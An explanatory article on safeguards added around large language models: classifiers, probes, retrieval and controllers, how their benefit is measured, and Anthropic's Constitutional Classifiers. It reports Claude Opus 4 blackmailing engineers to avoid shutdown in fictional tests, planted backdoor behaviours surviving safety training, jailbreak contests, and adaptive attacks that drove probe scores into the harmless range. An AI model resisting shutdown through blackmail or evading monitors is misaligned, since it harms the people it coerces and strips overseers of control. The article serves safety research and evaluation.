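# Monitors, retrieval and controllers added to large language models to reduce failures

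## Why are some failures of a language model hard to remove from the model itself?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, give help they should refuse or, where software lets them act, take actions nobody wanted. Developers try to train these failures away, and they also build separate programs around the model. Monitors flag suspect requests or answers, retrievers supply documents to answer from, and controllers restrict what the model writes or does. Below, "main model" means the language model whose failures these programs should reduce, and "added component" means any such monitor, retriever or controller.

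Some failures are hard to remove from a language model itself, partly because of how the model produces text. Developers therefore add other components, even though these cost money and have failures of their own.

### Text from weights

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, appends it, and the computation runs again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps, where the bar means "given":

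p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers that stay the same from one question to the next. The program turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer. The intermediate results for each token are called activations, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token.

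Training sets the weights in two stages. During pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training adjusts them further to make the model behave like a helpful and safe assistant. It uses example answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and researchers call them opaque because an engineer can print every one and still be unable to work out the rule behind a given answer.

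Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had this problem with its own models. In tests built on fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown up to 96% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company did not know whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether pretraining had produced it and post-training had failed to discourage it. Although Anthropic had carried out the training itself, it needed an experiment to find out. When it ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off, so it concluded that pretraining was largely the source.

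Researchers can partly see how a model works by altering parts of the network and watching what changes. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists several such results for refusals. Huang and colleagues traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. Chen and colleagues attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of the neurons. These results show where a behaviour is located, but not what rule it follows in a new case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such findings suggest some refusal behaviour is modular in particular models and settings, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

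### Training corrects examples, with no guarantee elsewhere

Nobody can edit the rule a model follows, so developers change its behaviour by training it on examples of what they want. Training adjusts the weights until the model does better on those examples. Its behaviour on other inputs depends on which pattern the training happened to strengthen, and developers can test only a sample of those inputs.

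Good behaviour learned in training may carry over only slightly to other situations, as Anthropic found when it tried to reduce blackmail by its models. The company collected situations that closely resembled its tests, in which a model had a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and trained on the responses where the model declined. The rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The mismatch between training and use had been larger when Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models. Almost all of the safety examples were ordinary chats without tools, and good behaviour in chat did not extend to settings where the model could act.

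Refusals of harmful requests have a similar weakness. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, and researchers have since called such training "shallow". Further into the answer, the trained model's probabilities resemble those of a model without safety training, so the training does little to stop an attack that gets past the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to generating text one token at a time. Each new token tends to fit the ones before it, so a model that has begun a refusal or a harmful answer tends to continue it.

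Later training can also undo a refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which further training on as few as ten adversarial examples broke a model's safeguards. It also cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that hidden behaviours they had planted survived standard safety training. In a 2026 study cited by the same paper, post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) degraded safety, and the paper calls deep alignment an open challenge. Companies often adapt a finished model to their own field, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) summarises several studies in which even harmless adaptation weakened refusals.

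Researchers are trying to make safety training less shallow. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes a training design in which the model writes an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. Ordinary refusal training mostly changes the probabilities of the opening words. With this design, the differences from a version without the safety training spread over the whole assessment and peak near the decision. The reply still depends heavily on that decision, since overwriting it could make the reply safer or less safe. The weak point has therefore moved and perhaps shrunk, but I would not say it has gone.

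### Knowledge stops at a date, and single facts resist editing

The weights also hold the model's knowledge, and they stop changing when training ends. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. It cannot report later events from its weights alone, though it can still produce fluent answers about them.

In medicine, an outdated answer can be dangerous. Cacioli and colleagues (2025) wrote 363 questions from two versions of an American guideline for treating COVID-19. On questions about the newer version, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76% and Llama-2 scored 35%. Both models' training data predated that version. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which have later cutoffs, scored above 90%. All four models are from 2024 or earlier. The later models were also better in general, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference, and it cannot alone explain the 41-point gap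 between the two older models. But even a more capable model could not recall a guideline that did not exist when its training ended.

Correcting one outdated fact in a language model is hard because the same weights contribute to many answers, so a change that teaches the model one thing disturbs others. In a database, the fact would have its own cell and could be overwritten. In the severe form of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, the model loses earlier learning as it takes in new material. Training small add-on modules takes less computation than retraining the whole network, but it does not reliably prevent the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), which found that training a model on new information at first lowered its rate of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements presented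 as fact, and later raised it.

A language model may get facts wrong even when its training text repeats them many times. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the example of references to books and articles. These appear repeatedly on web pages, in CVs and in bibliographies, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

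### Training and scoring can reward a confident guess

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues give it a mathematical form. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of errors in the text that it generates. Then

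err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a gap in calibration: it compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their total probability in the training text. For birthdays both subtracted terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore also produce wrong ones.

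As a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so bad data cannot be the only cause of these mistakes.

Post-training should teach the model to say "I don't know", but most well-known benchmarks reward guessing instead. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is more than abstaining earns, however small p is. If a wrong answer loses L points, the average becomes p − (1 − p)L, and guessing scores better than abstaining only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model would have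 to be more than 75% sure of its answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

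Grading models by accuracy alone also discourages remedies. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on four leading models from 2025. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but when each error lost one point, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models followed the same pattern. Announcing the penalty in the question helped, but was not enough on its own. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know", which would have scored zero.

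According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), RLHF also pushes models toward confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, because human raters often prefer them.

Whether hallucination can ever be eliminated is in dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs, while OpenAI calls it avoidable because a model can abstain. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, which would appear to include an abstention. The difference between "I don't know" and a false date is what matters to a user, and the proof does not rule out a model that admits ignorance more often.

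### The case for repairing the model anyway

Training can still reduce some failures. Anthropic lowered the 22% rate to 3% by rewriting the example responses to include reasoning about values and ethics. It then achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which the model advises a user facing a moral dilemma, a situation very different from the test. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. Training has also reduced reasoning failures. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which post-training had taught to work through problems in writing, spelled the word out and counted reliably.

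A stronger objection to added components is that they can hide a fault that someone should have repaired. If Anthropic had installed a monitor to block blackmailing emails, blackmail would have vanished from the record, but the gap in training that allowed it (very few safety examples with tools) would have kept causing other bad behaviour that the monitor was not designed to detect. Retrieval can similarly hide a model's habit of guessing. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds no good answer. The model therefore still guesses when the documents don't contain the answer.

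I find this objection strong where developers know what the fault is and have time to retrain, but weaker for faults they haven't found. After training on situations like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a model choosing catastrophic action on its own. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that training a model to reject harmful requests is not yet robust enough, so the company also monitors what users send.

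### Where a component can attach

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant which antiviral the current guideline recommends for a patient with poor kidney function, and tells it to place the order.

Before the model answers, a text classifier, usually a smaller language model that reads only the text, can score the request for danger and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Questions about doses can resemble questions about poisoning, so the threshold determines both what share of dangerous requests the monitor catches (its recall) and what share of harmless requests, such as a pharmacist's, it flags by mistake (its false positive rate). A controller may then pass the request on, refuse it, or send it to a less capable model.

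Next, a retriever searches the hospital's guidelines and places the relevant passages in the main model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets the main model use a guideline newer than its training cutoff without any change to its weights.

As the main model processes this input, it produces activations. A probe, which is a small classifier, can read these activations, and developers can train it to recognise patterns such as that of a request for a cyberattack. The probe adds little computation because the main model produces the activations anyway, whereas checking all traffic with a second model of similar size could double the cost. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and a language model checks only the uncertain cases. Activations may also help detect false answers, since there is evidence that models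 carry usable signals of their own uncertainty.

The main model then starts to write. Before the software picks the next token, a controller can raise some probabilities and lower others, or rule out any drug that the hospital does not stock.

A monitor can also compare the finished answer with the guideline passages and flag statements that the passages do not support. A flagged statement may still be true. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that a model may add an accurate detail from its training that is absent from the source. A pharmacist would probably want to see the flag whether the statement is true or false.

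The last stage is the action, when the assistant has a draft order and access to the ordering system. A controller can let it save the draft but block it from sending anything until a person approves. This restriction holds whether or not any monitor noticed a mistake in the dose.

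## How is the benefit of an added component measured?

A developer who puts a monitor in front of a main model wants to know how many failures it prevents, how much it costs, how much delay it adds and how many harmless requests it turns away. Published tests usually measure only how well the monitor distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A monitor can do this well and still prevent few failures, because the main model would have refused many of the requests the monitor catches.

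### From scores to alerts

A monitor's recall, false positive rate and precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) all depend on the threshold at which it raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0 (*When No Benchmark Exists*, 2026).

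AUROC gives equal weight to every comparison between a harmful and a harmless case. But an operator who can flag only 1% of harmless requests needs to know how many harmful requests score above 99% of the harmless ones. Suppose half of the harmful requests score above every harmless request, and the other half score above exactly 90% of them. The AUROC is then 0.95, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, the monitor misses the entire second half, so its recall is only 50%.

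Real monitors show the same gap. Gao (2026) tested one that combined activations with text features in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Its AUROC was 0.957, but at a threshold set to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it should have flagged. In a test of agents (language models that act through software tools), a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and therefore labels the evidence insufficient, though a recall of zero is still hard to reconcile with the AUROC.

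AUROC can be higher for the worse monitor. In an exploratory analysis, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, and it raised fewer false alarms.

Comparing monitors' recall at a fixed false positive rate is more useful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

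### The failures left over

Recall still counts every harmful request alike. If the main model would have refused a request anyway, catching it prevents nothing. What matters is how many harmful requests get an answer once the monitor is in place. If every alert stops the answer, then

left-over failures = share of requests that are harmful × chance that the main model answers them × monitor's miss rate on those answered requests

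An invented example shows how far this can differ from recall. Of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the main model answers 100 of those.

| Type of request | Number | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful, main model would answer | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful, main model would refuse | 900 | 850 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |

The monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so its recall is 90%, but failures fall only from 100 to 50. The formula gives the same result: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 is 50 in a million. Using the overall miss rate of 10% in place of 0.5 would have predicted 10 failures. The monitor raises 10,890 alerts, of which 9,990 are false, so its precision is about 8%. Only about 1 alert in 220 prevents a failure.

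Now suppose a second monitor flags only 600 of the 900 requests that the model refuses, but 90 of the 100 that it answers. Its recall is 69%, so it would rank last by that measure, but it leaves 10 failures instead of 50. This matters in practice because Karne found that all seven monitors in the main comparison were weaker on answered requests than on refused ones.

The same monitor also prevents more successful attacks in some models than in others. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used harmful requests supplied as images to test a monitor that reads both text and images. Qwen3-VL-8B refused most of the requests without the monitor, which reduced the attack success rate from 6% to 0%. Pixtral-12B usually answered them, and the monitor reduced the rate from 60% to 2%.

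A model may refuse a request once and answer it on the next try, so the number of requests answered depends on how many tries the test allows. Karne sampled eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if at least one response complied. This is a suitable measure of the risk from a persistent attacker, but it overstates the risk from someone who asks once. The formula also treats all failures as equally bad, so an operator worried about both insults and weapons would need a separate count for each.

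### Why most alerts are false

Although the monitor in the example flags only 1% of harmless requests, more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small share of them swamps the real cases. If b is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

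Better recall would hardly improve precision. A monitor that caught all 1,000 harmful requests at the same false positive rate would have a precision of 9%. For half the alerts to be correct at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

The classic statement of this problem comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

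Axelsson assumed that a single security officer had to respond to the alarms. He cited studies of power stations and factories suggesting that operators lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings are false, and he feared that the officer would ignore the system. For several detectors of the time, he estimated that between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. A language model's operator may be better placed, because a more expensive model can check the alerts before they reach a person. An early stage of a cascade can therefore be useful even if its precision is too low to justify blocking someone on its alerts alone.

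AUROC stays the same as harmful cases become rarer, so it doesn't reflect the resulting drop in precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a 2026 paper on predicting violence, gives the example of a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 whose precision is about 70% when half the people assessed go on to be violent, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do.

The false positive rate matters just as much for agents. *StepShield* (2026) compares two monitors on a test set in which 8.1% of cases involve rogue behaviour. One had 95% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, so 60% of its alerts were real. The other had 86% recall but a 78% false positive rate, so only 9% of its alerts were real. If only 0.1% of cases involved rogue behaviour, as in the invented example, fewer than 2% of even the better monitor's alerts would be real.

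A monitor can also interrupt an agent at many points during one task. If each check has a false positive rate p, and the checks err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Real checks on the same task are unlikely to be fully independent, so the increase may be smaller. A test should therefore count false alarms per task, because a user gains little from a task that stops halfway, even if every other check was correct.

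### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs the same main model with and without the component, both on realistic traffic and against attackers who adapt to the component. It also uses a validated judge of success and measures the component's cost and any loss of usefulness.

The comparison with and without the component has a precedent in the safety of drones and self-driving cars. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures:

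safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor

availability cost = usefulness without the monitor − usefulness with it

The safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, and the residual hazard is what remains, so together they equal the hazard of the model alone. In the invented example, the model alone gives 100 harmful answers, and the monitor stops 50 of them. If every alert blocks a request, the monitor also blocks 9,990 harmless requests, which is its availability cost. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes tests that replay the same scenarios with and without a monitor to count both its benefits and its needless interventions.

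The same comparison works for retrievers and controllers. Someone testing the pharmacist's assistant could ask it the same questions with and without retrieval. Retrieval may correct an outdated recommendation, but it may also replace a good answer with a bad one, so the test has to count both corrections and new errors. Guerin and colleagues caution that a result holds only for the model and conditions tested.

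Unless the main model is also tested alone, a monitor can be credited with refusals that came from the model. When Zhang and colleagues sent 100 disguised harmful requests to a system protected by a text classifier, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 and the main model refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier accounted for fewer than half of the refusals. Even that share may overstate its benefit, since the model might have refused some of the requests the classifier blocked.

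Zhang and colleagues also show how an unrealistic test can overstate a monitor's performance. The classifier blocked 98 of 100 requests when the test gave it the plain request behind each disguise. A deployed monitor never sees the plain request, so a fair test must give it only what it would receive in use.

The harmless traffic has to be realistic too, because the operator uses it to set the threshold, and there has to be enough of it. Gao requires at least log(0.05) / log(1 − α) independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate below a limit α. That is 59 cases for a 5% limit and, by the same formula, 299 for a 1% limit. One of Gao's test sets had only 23, so Gao set no threshold for it.

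Even with enough cases, a threshold won't be reliable if those cases differ from later traffic. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced between 18.7% and 20%. Kramár and colleagues deliberately introduced such a difference by choosing thresholds on ordinary traffic unrelated to coding, then measuring false alarms on coding requests.

Attackers change their requests when a monitor blocks them, so testing it on a fixed list of old attacks gives little indication of how well it will hold up. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) gave their simulated attackers knowledge of the defence. One probe had separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the harmless range. A text classifier cut the same attack's success rate from 74%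 to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time, which shows why testing against one attack is not enough. These results come from an older, weakly protected model, Vicuna-7B, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

Researchers must also decide whether each attack succeeded, and in most studies the judge is a program or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat such a judge as an imperfect stand-in for the standard that researchers care about. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if both measure the same thing accurately. For instance, an attack that gets several tries has an advantage over one that gets a single try. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites evidence that stricter criteria lower the reported success of popular attacks,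 so a monitor may appear to improve only because its testers changed judges.

Researchers can check a judge against people, as Karne did by having two annotators review the judge's labels. They can also compare the judge's scores for two versions of a model that are identical except that one has had its refusals removed. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, the judge's safety scores separated such pairs almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00. This confirms that a judge can detect a large, known difference, but it is weaker evidence about borderline answers, where automatic judges often disagree.

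A monitor that blocks everything leaves no failures and has perfect recall, so safety results mean little without a measure of how much usefulness is lost. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the false positive rate to measure usefulness because, in its developers' experience, false alarms annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. In a test of vision software for landing aircraft, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that several monitors together rejected about half the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the aircraft can do when the software's output is unavailable.

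When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary request. They gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks only a twenty-fifth of the weight they gave those on ordinary traffic. A company that serves mainly security researchers would probably choose different weights, but could do so only if the test reported each error rate separately.

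## How much do classifiers that read text reduce harmful answers?

Text classifiers have prevented about 95% of harmful answers in tests that ran the same main model with and without them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), they cut the success rate of jailbreaks against a Claude model from 86% to below 5%. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), a small open model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts without a classifier and 17 with one. Both results depend on which prompts the researchers chose, and much of the downside of classifiers is that they block harmless questions that sound dangerous.

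### From a written policy to a threshold

Developers start with a written policy that defines harmful content. Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba, has a policy with eight categories of harmful content, such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation. A ninth category, for jailbreaks, applies only to requests.

Next, the developers need labelled examples. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team collected 1.19 million, some from people and some from language models. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team took many of those from models that had only been through pretraining. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. Checked against labels from people, the vote reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

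F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score just above 0.9 leaves room for a fair number of wrong labels, and a classifier can learn those mistakes too.

The developers then fine-tune a smaller language model, continuing its training on the labelled examples until it gives the right labels. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. If a classifier gives a score, the operator also chooses a threshold.

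The mix of training examples also affects how strict a classifier is. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, its classifier moved some borderline cases from "unsafe" to "safe". The team used this effect to train a strict classifier and a lenient one, and labelled an example "controversial" whenever the two disagreed. An operator can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

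Traditional classifiers, such as those in OpenAI's moderation service, are not given the policy itself but learn it indirectly from labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Developers who change the policy must therefore retrain them. The version of Qwen3Guard that judges whole texts has the policy in its instructions, but the Qwen Team trained it on labels that follow that one policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes any policy a developer supplies, along with the text to be classified, and reasons in writing about how the policy applies before giving a decision. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and apply it without collecting any examples.

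This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which models had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46% of texts, and OpenAI's internal version for 52%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that written reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out the relevant texts, and the reasoning model reviews only those. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

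### Reading the request, the finished answer or the answer in progress

A classifier that reads the request can block it before the main model does any work, but it has to classify the request without the model's answer. Classifying the finished answer avoids this problem, but the user has to wait until the main model has written the whole text and the classifier has checked it. An answer can also be hard to classify without its request. For example, "yes, double the amount" could refer to flour or a poison.

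Chatbots usually display an answer while they are writing it, so some classifiers score it token by token. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which processes all the text so far at each token and outputs a safety label and a category of harm. The software can then stop the answer partway, but the user may have already read some of it.

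### What scores on public test sets can show

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is among the best-known text classifiers. WildGuard, released in 2024, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The Qwen Team compared both with its own Qwen3Guard classifiers on seven sets of English requests. The average F1 scores, out of 100, were 79 for Llama Guard 3, 76 for Llama Guard 4, 86 for WildGuard and 90 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

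The Qwen3Guard average uses whichever mode did better on each test set. An operator has to choose one mode in advance, and the average is then about 86 in either mode. That is level with WildGuard and slightly below the 87 scored by PolyGuard, another classifier in the comparison. Qwen3Guard has a clearer lead on answers, where even its smallest version averages about 82 in strict mode, compared with 80 for WildGuard.

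The scores in the two modes also show how much the definition of harm varies between test sets. On ToxicChat, which consists of questions to a public chatbot, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 69 in strict mode and 83 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, it scored 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. A classifier may therefore score low because its policy differs from that of the people who labelled the test, rather than because it classifies poorly.

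Classifiers also do best on data like their training data. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same classifier design on several datasets. The version trained on WildGuardMix, WildGuard's training data, scored 89 on the WildGuardMix test set, while the version trained on ToxicChat scored 74.

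None of these scores shows how many harmful answers a classifier prevents, which takes a test with and without it.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic aimed only to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which make a model answer nearly every question in a field. They reasoned that a person without expertise would need many detailed, reliable answers to complete a weapons project, and could not tell which answers were wrong.

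Their policy, which they call a constitution, lists harmful and harmless categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. To vary these, the team translated them, rephrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. Including the harmless categories made the classifiers over 40% more robust at the same limits on false alarms, probably because the classifiers learned to distinguish ordinary chemistry from harmful chemistry more precisely.

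The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. The output classifier reads only the answer and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, the team compared every one of these estimates with the label y of the complete answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless):

loss = λ × L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, p(harmful | w₁ … wₜ))

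BCE, or binary cross-entropy, grows as an estimate moves away from the label. L_next measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, and including it helps keep the classifier from fitting the examples too closely. λ sets the weight of this term. During training, the team gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest so far, because in use a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer. The output classifier does not receive the request, so the team also trained the input classifier to block requests that would make the answer unintelligible on its own.

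Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and their best-known results come from both. People attacked an early prototype, in which classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded that same model. Anthropic invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When an answer had to match the full detail, the most successful participant got six across all their attempts.

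One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a bug in the surrounding software let it send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alert. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A system that refuses this much is easier to defend, so the red-teaming is weak evidence of how well a system practical for everyday use would resist attacks.

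Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected to the contest's goal. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. The contest did expose such gaps. Over 30 reports included a half-detailed answer to the easiest question, and four included one to the hardest.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model, meant only as an illustration, to show why partial success might not be enough for an attacker. Suppose a project has n steps, and a person completes each step with probability 0.95 after a full answer and 0.5 after a half-detailed one. An attacker who gets full answers 60% of the time and half-detailed ones otherwise completes each step with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The classifiers therefore multiply the chance of finishing the project by (0.77/0.95)ⁿ. This factor is about 1 in 36,000 for 50 steps but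 about 1 in 3 for five, so Willison's objection still largely holds for short projects. The model also assumes that one failed step ends the project, whereas a real attacker could ask again.

For the second system, the team fine-tuned a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added many more harmless categories and limited the constitution to chemical weapons. These classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software generated the attacks by combining known and new jailbreak techniques, including some that were not in the classifiers' training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a separate test of the output classifier, harmful information got out before the answer stopped in 1.17% of attempts.

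With Claude's safety training alone, attacks succeeded 86% of the time in the automated test but only 14% of the time on a sample of prompts from the human red-teaming. These baselines mostly reflect how the team chose the prompts. For the automated test, the team had removed every prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. On the red-teaming sample, such a model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because the participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the classifiers. The input classifier lowered the success rate on this sample from 14% to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%.

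In February 2025, Anthropic put a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons online for a week and let people try to make it answer eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, since an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the result shows that a motivated stranger could find a universal jailbreak.

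The second system had much smaller drawbacks than the prototype. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. The rise was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be zero or somewhat more than 0.38 points. An increase of 0.38 points would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

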